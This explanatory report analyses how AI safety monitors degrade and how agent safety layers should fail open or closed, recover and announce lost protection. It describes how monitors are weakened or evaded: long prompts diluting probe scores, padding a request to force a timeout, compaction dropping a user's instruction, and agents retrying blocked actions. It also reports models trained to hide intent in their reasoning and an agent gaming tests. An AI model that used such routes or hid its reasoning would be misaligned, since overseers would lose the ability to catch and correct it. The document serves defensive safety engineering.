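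A monitor can also have the whole text and still lack the information that matters. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gives an example in which system records show that a process has overwritten more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is adding ".locked" to their names, which is how ransomware behaves. The agent should stop the process immediately, but it decides to log an alert and wait for a person to review it. Without the records, that decision seems cautious.

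Llama Guard 4, which received only the proposed action, caught none of 24 such cases. A language-model judge that also received the state of the system caught all 24 without blocking the correct action in any of them. Some of the difference may come from using another model as the judge, and the researchers designed the cases to depend on the missing information. Still, a guard can't determine from the words "log and wait" alone whether waiting is dangerous.

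### Probes moved from short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues measured how much worse a probe performs when its input gets longer. They trained probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

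| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
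| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, given instructions | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, so the columns are not perfectly comparable, but that could hardly explain a rise from 10% to 88%.

The linear probe fails because it averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 belong to the attack and score 5 each, while the others score −1. The average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. If the same attack sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, its tokens still score 5, but the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack.

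Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The researchers compromised by averaging the scores of each run of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

The two probes that missed most of the long attacks also had the fewest false alarms of the probes in the table. An operator who judged them by user complaints would have thought they were working very well.

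### Added documents and unfamiliar languages

Many AI products search for relevant documents and add them to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard model's verdict. It gave each of 6,795 harmful queries to five guards twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia.

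The guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of the queries on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. About 72% of those changes were from right to wrong, and the rest corrected mistakes. A single document caused most of the effect. When the guards judged answers instead of queries, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable guard on queries but among the steadier ones on answers, so a good result in one position is weak evidence of how the same guard would perform in the other. With eight or more documents, most of the queries were too long for Llama Guard 2 to process at once, and the researchers had to leave it out of that test.

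Language can matter more than added documents. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guards built on the same model, using a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Across several languages, the guard trained in English averaged 64 and the one trained in multiple languages averaged 82. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, also found that guards did best in English, and warns that English tests overstate how well they work in other languages.

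Not every monitor loses accuracy this way. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect when an agent has read instructions planted in its material. Probes trained in one language worked well in another. Activations may represent some things similarly across languages, but the result covers only two languages and one task.

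### A new model under an old probe

A probe depends on the exact model it was trained with, much as a pressure sensor's calibration applies only to that sensor. Developers often change the model without updating the probe.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran 2,520 tests on two models. Each test measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of tests.

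The damage depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but had moved.

A probe's design also affects how much its performance drops when the model is updated. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes dropped 8.1 points after one round of fine-tuning with 256 examples. Probes that compare each activation with a fixed set of reference examples dropped no more than 1.2 points on average after any update to the same model.

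AUC can stay the same during a serious failure, however, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where they fall relative to the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold. An update that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUC. But if it raises them by one standard deviation, about 9% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. If it lowers them by one standard deviation, only 0.04% will, and many harmful prompts will also pass.

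Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that something close to this happens with real updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to a newer version of the model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of their 18 main tests.

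An update to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, made the probe too lenient. The share of harmful prompts it detected fell from 74% to 37%. The false alarm rate also fell, to about a twentieth of its earlier value, so users would have noticed only an improvement.

Most of the updates in the first group turned a raw text-prediction model into a chat model, and the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. The other nine tests mostly updated models that already followed instructions. There, the rate doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less than that in six. The second group is closer to the updates a product in use receives, so its failure rate of one in three is probably the better guide. But nine tests give only a rough figure, and the researchers formatted the prompts differently in the two groups.

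### Reasoning that stops reflecting the model

An agent's written reasoning can be the most informative input a monitor has. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent may write that it plans to make a test pass without fixing the bug, and the finished code might not reveal this.

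But training can break the link between the text and the behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led them to hide their intent. The monitor would then find fewer suspicious passages even though the behaviour had hardly improved. This makes it hard to use the same text as both a sensor and a training target.

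*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that could give early warning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A drop in either means the monitor is losing information. Neither measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer, so a clear and complete explanation could still be wrong about what caused the answer.

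### Confidence is a poor warning light

A monitor's low confidence can indicate unreliable input only if the monitor is well calibrated, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpense language models as content moderators on seven sets of about 200 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 37 percentage points. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest gap of the five models in the main ranking, at 13 points, but missed 54% of the harmful items. A monitor can therefore be well calibrated on average and still miss most harmful content.

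These were mostly small models not trained specifically for moderation. The dedicated guards Hu tested raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more of the harmful content outside the categories they were built to cover.

### Measuring health without knowing the answers

Nobody knows which of a monitor's verdicts on live traffic are right. If people had already labelled every exchange, the monitor would be unnecessary. Operators can use four indirect methods to estimate the monitor's accuracy.

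The most direct way to check a monitor's sensors is to insert test cases whose answers are known. If these pass through the same logging and formatting as live traffic, they also test the channels that feed the classifier. It is hard to make them representative. In a test with only short attacks, the attention probe for Gemini would have appeared to miss 10%, but it missed 88% of long ones. The number of cases matters too, because a monitor that misses 3% of attacks would still catch all 100 in a test about one time in 20.

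She and colleagues used a variation that needs no labels. They changed the input in a way that should not affect the verdict and counted how often the verdict changed. This detects instability, but a guard that labels everything safe would get a perfect score because its verdict would never change.

A second method is to compare different monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of attacks and both miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they never disagree and both miss 10%. Frequent disagreement shows that at least one of them is making mistakes, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

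Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and that more accurate models did so more often. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4%.

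Neither of those studies tested monitors, but Cunningham and colleagues did. They found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. As with airspeed and radar, adding a different kind of input seems to help more than adding another of the same kind.

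A second model can also estimate whether each of the guard's verdicts is correct. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) developed this method in *CorrectGuard* for services whose privacy rules forbid people from reading users' messages. They trained the evaluators on 13 labelled public datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn and testing on it.

The evaluators ranked verdicts well enough to help an operator choose which ones to check again. An operator could accept the 24% to 36% of verdicts rated most likely to be correct with an error rate of no more than 10%, although the guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of the whole set. But an operator could not use the estimates to measure a guard's overall accuracy, because even the best-calibrated evaluator's confidence was off by about 20 points on average.

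Operators can also watch for drift, a change in the distribution of scores over time. Drift is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since scores also change when the mix of users changes, for example at the start of a school term. And a monitor can lose much of its ability to detect attacks with almost no drift. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and the monitor normally catches 90% of attacks and flags 500 requests in a million. Only nine of those flags are for attacks. If the monitor starts missing half of the attacks it used to catch, the total falls by only four or five flags, far less than it ordinarily varies from one million requests to the next.

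Holding the prompts fixed removes the effect of changing users. Shire and Kim stored a set of harmless prompts and scored them before and after each update. A standard statistical test for any change in the score distribution caught most of the damaging updates but raised false alarms for 46% of the harmless ones. A more specific check used the mean and spread of the scores to estimate how many would now exceed the threshold. It caught 92% of the damaging updates and raised false alarms for 10% of the harmless ones. Because it uses only harmless prompts, it can't measure how many attacks the probe now misses.

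The fourth method is to measure coverage, the share of activity that the monitor checked. This is the best way to find missing logs, timeouts and truncated transcripts. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents is outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups.

That is a low figure, but 0.1% of ten million interactions is still 10,000, and the unmonitored interactions are not a random sample. Unusual behaviour may be most likely in unusual setups. The total must also come from a source independent of the monitor. If the monitor counts only the actions in its own log, an action that never reaches the log is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and reported coverage stays at 100%. Even an accurate count shows only that the monitor processed the data, not that it reached the right verdict.

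### Where the comparison with physical sensors breaks down

A computer can detect a blocked airspeed probe because known equations relate speed, lift, weight and wind. No equation relates the harmfulness of a request to anything else a computer can measure, so an AI monitor can't calculate what its score should have been. It can, however, check the record of an agent's actions. If the transcript records 40 changed files and the operating system counted 55, the transcript is incomplete, but the counts don't show whether the changes were harmful.

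Whether content is unsafe is also less definite than a speed. The seven datasets that Hu combined define unsafe content differently, from immoral acts to veiled insults about ethnic groups. Two monitors can disagree because they follow different policies, even if neither is broken.

Physical sensors can use different physical effects, as radar and cameras do, but an AI monitor and the model it guards may have learned from much of the same text. In Anthropic's system, the second classifier is a Claude model and the probe reads the guarded model's activations. If the guarded model has not learned to recognise a certain danger, the probe may have nothing to detect, and the classifier may miss the danger because it has not learned to recognise it either. This would be a common-cause failure between the monitor and the model it guards. The comparison of probes with classifiers doesn't measure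 this kind of failure, because it covers only how the monitors' scores relate to each other.

Repeating a measurement also helps less when the sensor is a language model. Averaging many readings from a noisy sensor brings the result closer to the truth, but a language model that always chooses its most probable answer will usually repeat its mistake. When Hu repeated the tests with three random seeds, the error rates barely changed.

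Developers can replay an AI monitor's past inputs, which they can't do with the air that passed through a Pitot tube. They can save a large set of prompts, including long ones and ones in many languages, and run them through a new model before any user has access to it. Much of the damage that Shire and Kim measured would have been detectable before release.

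## What should an AI monitor do once its inputs are unreliable?

Replaying old prompts before a release can catch some failures, but others appear in the middle of a task, such as when the classifier times out, a log goes missing, or the conversation grows too long for the monitor to read. The agent is then waiting to run its next command, and the safety layer has to allow it, block it, or choose a response in between.

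### Comparing the two costs

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost if a harmful action goes ahead, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Without a usable check, blocking is cheaper on average when:

p·H > (1 − p)·B

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and blocking a harmless one costs 1 unit, perhaps a few minutes of somebody's time.

| Action | Cost if harmful | Average cost of allowing | Average cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
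| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting records from a live database | 100,000 | 10 | About 1 | Block |
| Posting a comment in the team's own chat | 100 | 0.01 | About 1 | Allow and log |

The break-even point is a harm cost of about 10,000. An agent may take both of these actions within a minute, so a single setting for the whole system will be wrong for one of them. Failing open everywhere makes the cost on the database ten times what it should be, and failing closed everywhere makes the cost on the chat 100 times what it should be. The layer should therefore choose whether to fail open or closed separately for each class of action. It can often identify the class from the tool and the destination, without judging the content.

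Arcjet, which sells security checks for software, makes a similar distinction. When its service can't evaluate a piece of text, a direct check lets the text through, but the default for an agent's tool call that it can't evaluate is to deny the call.

The chance of harm also varies by class. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs approval for most actions that cross its boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing model denied seven of the 720, or about 1%. If all seven were harmful, the break-even harm cost for boundary-crossing actions is only about 100.

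These calculations assume that the check fails at random, but an attacker may be able to make it fail, for instance by padding a request until the monitor runs out of time. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and every attack times out, along with one in 1,000 harmless requests. About 9% of the requests that time out are then attacks. If blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and allowing an attack does 100, allowing a request that timed out does 9 units of harm on average and blocking it does 0.9, so blocking is now better. This reasoning applies when a single strange request times out, because an outage that affects every customer is not evidence about any particular request.

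### Six steps between normal operation and a halt

Allowing and blocking are the two extremes. The table lists six fallbacks, roughly in order of how much they restrict the agent.

| Step | When to take it | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter thresholds | The scores are noisier than usual but still separate harmful actions from harmless ones | A complete input and recent test cases for setting the threshold |
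| A second monitor | The first one times out or fails known test cases | An input that the fault has not affected |
| Fewer permissions | No monitor can judge the content reliably | A permission list that the agent cannot change |
| Delayed or reversible actions only | The fault will probably clear, but some work has to continue | A correct list of what can be undone, and backups that work |
| Human approval | An action can neither wait nor be undone | An attentive person and an accurate record of the action |
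| Halt | Nobody is available, the record is missing, or the agent keeps attempting blocked actions | A stop control that works without the monitor, and a safe place to stop |

A system doesn't have to take these steps in order. If the logs are missing, it should skip the first two, because a stricter threshold or a second monitor can't recover the missing text.

A stricter threshold can block many more harmless actions. If Claude Code's slower second stage failed and the quick first stage decided alone, it would block about 21 times as many. It would also miss fewer dangerous actions, so relying on it is reasonable during a short fault. But a stricter threshold doesn't help when the score no longer separates attacks from harmless prompts, as with a linear probe's average over a very long prompt. Any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag nearly every harmless prompt of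 that length.

Claude Code makes limited use of a second monitor. According to Anthropic, the first auto-mode request of a session tests whether the default classifier model is available. If it isn't, the session uses another model, and the choice stays fixed after that test. A substitute model can help when a server is overloaded, but not when the transcript is truncated, because it would read the same truncated text.

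Reducing permissions is the closest equivalent to a car's limp-home mode, and it doesn't require judging content. In Claude Code, dontAsk mode refuses every action that would otherwise require a person's approval. The agent can still read files and run commands the user approved in advance, such as a particular test suite. A fixed list like this is equally effective whether the classifier is working normally, slow or completely wrong, though it can't detect misuse of a permitted command.

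Delaying a decision can result in a lower expected loss than allowing or blocking. In the chat example, the expected loss is 0.01 for allowing the comment unchecked and 1 for refusing it. If holding the comment for ten minutes adds a loss of 0.005, and the monitor then recovers and catches 90% of harmful comments, the total expected loss is 0.006. This advantage disappears if the outage lasts all afternoon.

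Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Claude Code lets the agent edit most files in the user's project without consulting the classifier, because version control keeps a record that people can review. But `git reset --hard` returns the files to the last version saved in version control and permanently destroys any unsaved work. Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved work before such a command runs and gives the result to the classifier. A fallback that permits only reversible actions needs the same check, because otherwise it may let the agent destroy the only copy of someone's work.

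### How much protection does human approval add?

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that handing decisions to a person was not the safest fallback. Each tester worked on a coding task with an agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

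In this study, people caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse over a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study probably understates what a careful developer would catch. The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would have had no consequences for them, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product beats manual review. Still, the company reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. If a monitor that catches 89% fails and a person answering dozens of prompts an hour replaces it, the system loses most of its protection even though someone approves every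 action. Human approval is more useful as a fallback for a few consequential actions, while routine ones wait or run under fixed permissions.

### What coding agents do when the reviewer fails

Claude Code and Codex both let a second model approve actions, and they limit how often the agent can try again. The table compares their documented behaviour, based on Anthropic's current list of error messages and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

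| Situation | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer keeps refusing | After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user decides | After three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
| The reviewer gives no verdict | The action does not run, and the agent may retry | The agent learns that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe |
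| Work that needs no reviewer | Reading files and making most edits in the project | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| The user disagrees with a refusal | The user can approve a retry by hand | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

A turn is the work an agent does in response to one user message. When Anthropic's server performs the review, Claude Code also ends the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Earlier versions refused each unreviewed action but did not end the turn.

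Codex stops after ten refusals within 50 reviews, while Claude Code pauses after 20 in total, so the two limits respond to different patterns. If the reviewer refuses two of every three actions, and never three in a row, Codex stops at the 14th review and Claude Code pauses at the 29th. If it refuses one action in six, Codex never stops, because no run of 50 reviews contains ten refusals, but Claude Code pauses after about 120 reviews. A total count catches an agent whose refused actions are infrequent but persistent, but in a very long session false alarms alone will also reach the limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, that takes about 5,000 harmless actions.

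Both products now distinguish a missing verdict from a refusal. This matters because the agent should find a safer approach after a refusal but can retry the same action after a timeout. Vaughan (2026), in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, reports that Codex users could not tell the two apart before an update in April 2026. Vaughan lists a full context window, a cut-off answer and a network fault as ways the reviewer can fail. Codex has reduced the context window problem by sending only the new part of the transcript on follow-up reviews.

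Claude Code can also shorten an overlong transcript by compacting it, which replaces the older conversation with a summary. When a user tells Claude "don't push", meaning that it should not upload code, the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation at each check. It therefore loses the instruction if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must hold throughout the session.

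A verdict can also be out of date. If another program changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code refuses to run the changed version until it gets a new review. It reuses a network approval for the same destination only until new content enters the conversation. Claude Code therefore handles old approvals much as the lorry's limiter should handle an old speed reading.

The handling of unattended runs has changed the most, because no one is there to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would terminate such a run after repeated refusals. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Error reference*, it also aborted the run when the transcript became too long for the classifier. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent generally keeps working.

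Letting a run continue after the monitor has repeatedly blocked the agent prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job. But it also removes a limit on how many times the agent can retry, and each attempt gives a dangerous action another chance to get past the monitor. A safer design would let the run continue but withdraw the tool that the agent keeps trying to misuse.

Leaving auto mode can remove protection. Some users have told Claude Code to allow every Python command without asking, and a Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules so that the classifier checks those commands, but the rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. A user with such a rule who switches to Manual mode because the classifier is down may expect to approve each risky command, but Python commands will run without a classifier check or a prompt.

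### What guardrail services do on timeout

Unlike coding agents, services that filter a model's text often let it through unchecked when the filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that a request to Azure OpenAI, the company's service for running OpenAI's models, completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response still carries the normal success code, so the application has to check the filter results for an error message to detect the failure.

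Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for attacks and harmful content. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in that region. In blocking mode it still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission. This is sensible because an outage usually ends by itself, while a missing permission could leave every request unscreened until someone fixes it. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* advises developers to record skipped checks separately from clean results, because a response with no block signal may never have been screened.

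OpenAI's Guardrails library, which developers build into their own applications, also fails open by default. If a check cannot run, the library returns the same value as when a check finds nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode and calls the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "fail-secure". Safety engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a system that goes to a safe state when it fails, so a developer who chooses a mode by its name could easily pick the wrong one.

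Failing open is defensible for many chatbots because one bad answer usually does limited harm, while a filter outage that blocked everything would stop thousands of applications at once. But the filtering service has no information about what an application does with the text, so it applies the same default to a recipe assistant and to a program that runs the model's output as a command. Developers therefore have to decide how their own application handles unfiltered text, for example by displaying a recipe but holding a command until the filter recovers.

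### The costs of being strict

When a safety layer fails closed, its own faults cause outages. Before a fix in 2026, an expired login token could make every classifier request fail in Claude Code's auto mode, which then refused every action it had to check until the token was renewed. Claude Code now renews the token and retries once. Much of the disruption from failing closed comes from small faults like this, which better engineering can remove without weakening the protection. A good boundary also limits how many actions an outage blocks. In OpenAI's snapshot, losing the reviewer would have held up 720 of 10,000 actions.

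If those 720 actions went to people instead, reviewing them would take four hours at 20 seconds each, and the quality of the decisions would probably fall long before the end. With the automatic reviewer working, only three of the 10,000 actions ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. A team sized for three questions cannot handle 720, just as Waymo's remote staff could not handle the requests that came in when traffic lights went dark across a whole city. Designers can set a maximum queue length in advance and make any further actions wait.

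The most serious objection to strictness is that people respond by removing the safety layer. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests lead users to choose Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or to write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

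Suppose the monitor is down 0.1% of the time. If it fails open, 0.1% of activity goes unchecked. If it fails closed and this annoys 1% of users so much that they switch it off for good, about 1% of activity goes unchecked, ten times as much. The comparison could reverse if attackers cause outages or attack mostly during them.

This is a good argument for failing open on actions that can do little harm, which cause most of the annoyance when blocked. It is much weaker for rare actions that could do 100,000 units of harm, because blocking those for a few minutes inconveniences few people. Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve one such category, sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even when everything is working. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

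### Returning to normal

A monitor that has failed may recover for a moment and fail again, like the flight-director bars that repeatedly disappeared and reappeared on Air France 447. An AI monitor must therefore work properly for a confirmation time before the system relies on it again.

The threshold for returning to normal operation should also be stricter than the threshold for leaving it. Suppose a system leaves normal operation when more than 5% of checks time out over ten minutes. If it returned as soon as the rate fell below 5%, a rate hovering around that level would repeatedly switch the agent's permissions back and forth. Requiring a rate below 1% for half an hour prevents this, but it can keep unnecessary restrictions in place for up to half an hour after each fault. Control engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on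 and off every few seconds.

A low timeout rate shows only that the monitor is responding. To test whether its responses are accurate, the system can send it 20 known attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks will catch at least 15 of the 20 about 99% of the time, while one that catches half will catch that many about 2% of the time. The test attacks should resemble the inputs that caused the problem, such as long transcripts.

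Recovery can also cause a second failure. If 1,000 agents are each holding 20 actions, the monitor receives 20,000 requests as soon as it returns. Claude Code waits before reporting some missing verdicts to the agent, which delays the agent's next attempt. A large system could also readmit agents in groups. Once the backlog clears, the monitor should review the actions that the system allowed and logged during the outage, starting with those that could do the most harm, because logging adds no protection if the logs are never reviewed.

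Checks can usually switch back on automatically once they pass their tests, since people forget to switch them on again, as with terrain warnings after GPS spoofing. Restoring the agent's wider permissions calls for more caution. A person should approve this if the cause of the fault is unknown, if an attacker may have caused it, or if the permissions cover irreversible actions. After a brief network fault with a known cause, it is reasonable to restore them automatically.

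Claude Code uses both approaches. When repeated refusals pause auto mode, the user resumes it by approving the action in the prompt. That approval is weak evidence that the classifier is working properly, because it mostly shows that the user wanted that action. If Anthropic has turned auto mode off from its servers, a session that receives this setting keeps auto mode off until the session ends. This prevents auto mode from repeatedly switching on and off, but someone in a long session may go without the classifier for hours after it has recovered.

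### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Two of its articles are directly relevant to fallbacks.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe stop with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider that sends every unchecked decision to a tired reviewer could therefore fall short of effective oversight even with a person in the loop.

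Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and to resist attempts to manipulate them. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not specify whether a system should fail open or fail closed, so a provider has to justify that choice for its own system.

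Neither duty applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to two later dates. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts, must comply from 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding assistant is not high-risk merely because it can delete files, so developers and customers still choose the fallback for most of the products described here.

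## How should a loss of protection be announced?

Many fallbacks give a person more to do, so the system has to make sure that person knows about the loss of protection. People will rarely notice it on their own. Suppose a driver meets a collision hazard on one trip in 1,000, and a working warning system catches 98% of these hazards. The driver then meets a hazard without a warning on about one trip in 50,000. If mud covers the radar and the system stops warning altogether, that rises to one trip in 1,000. The other 99.9% of trips need no warning, so the driver could easily go a year without noticing the failure.

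Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (holding back while it is silent). Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe how false alarms reduce compliance and missed dangers reduce reliance. When a protection fails, the notice has to reduce reliance before anyone experiences a missed danger.

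### Naming the part or the protection

A useful announcement says what protection has gone, what still works, what the person must do now and how long they have. For the lorry with the broken speed sensor, it might read: "Speed limiter off. Speedometer wrong. Brakes normal. Keep pace with slower lorries and stop at the next services." The driver needs four and a half seconds to read that at four words a second, and a lorry at 90 km/h travels about 110 metres in that time, so in an emergency the message should start with the action and leave the rest for later.

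The message could instead name the failed part, as in "wheel speed sensor fault". That helps a mechanic, but a driver can use it only if they know which functions depend on the sensor. Naming only the lost protection can also mislead. If the sensor reads 10% low, a driver who sees only "speed limiter off" will still trust the speedometer, which also reads 10% low.

It is usually best to name the lost protection first and then any reading the person should stop using. The screen on Air France 447 listed lost functions but did not show that the airspeed readings disagreed. The 737 MAX's AOA DISAGREE alert would have identified the bad angle-of-attack measurement, but not the system acting on it.

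### Why people ignore alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants in total. Participants used an alarm to help with a quality-control task while doing one or two other tasks. The researchers varied the alarm's predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real, from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check an alarm and no more than half of the alarms were real, most participants left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

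People often respond to about the same share of alarms as have proved real. In a 1995 experiment that Manzey and colleagues review, between 25% and 75% of alarms were real. Most participants matched their response rate to that share, and only about 10% answered every alarm or none. Matching is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are real, a person who answers all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63% of the time and ignores a quarter of the real dangers.

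In another experiment from 1995, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slowly when only 25% were. For many checks for rare sensor faults, the share of real alarms would be far below 25%. In the earlier example of a rare fault and an accurate check, it was only 9%.

In the second of the four experiments, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the raw data behind them, although checking took time from another task. The effect persisted when checking took more effort, but it depended on how busy the participants were.

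A degradation alert should come with evidence that its recipient can check quickly. If the sun is dazzling a camera, the driver can look up and confirm it. If a radar has shifted out of alignment, the driver can't see the problem, so the alert has to be right more often for the driver to respond to it.

The exact percentages may not apply outside the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues varied the alarm's predictive value by changing how often faults occurred, and when 90% of alarms were real, the absence of an alarm meant there was no fault only 41% of the time. A safety layer in a car or aircraft would be unacceptable if dangers were that common and it missed so many. Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms reduce only compliance with alarms or also trust in the alarm's silence.

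### Do graded alarms do better than on-off ones?

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how probable the danger is, while an on-off alarm gives the same signal whether the estimated probability is 51% or 99%. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) treat graded alarms and access to data for checking an alarm as two remedies for ignored alarms.

Earlier laboratory work favoured graded alarms. People with three-level alarms responded differently to different levels, and distinguished true alarms from false ones better than people with low-threshold on-off alarms. It is less clear whether a fourth level helps, because people may treat the top two levels alike and the bottom two alike.

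*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) found no such advantage. In the experiment, 18 students looked for weapons and blades in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. An automated aid gave advice that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the students knew how accurate it was. Each student saw 100 images with an on-off alarm and 100 with a four-level one. The table shows how often a bag contained a weapon or blade after each message, calculated from the experiment's settings.

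| Message | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-off: "Danger" | 50% | 79% |
| On-off: "Safe" | 16% | 5% |
| Graded: "Danger" | 69% | 89% |
| Graded: "Warning" | 41% | 43% |
| Graded: "Possible safe" | 20% | 22% |
| Graded: "Safe" | 9% | 2% |

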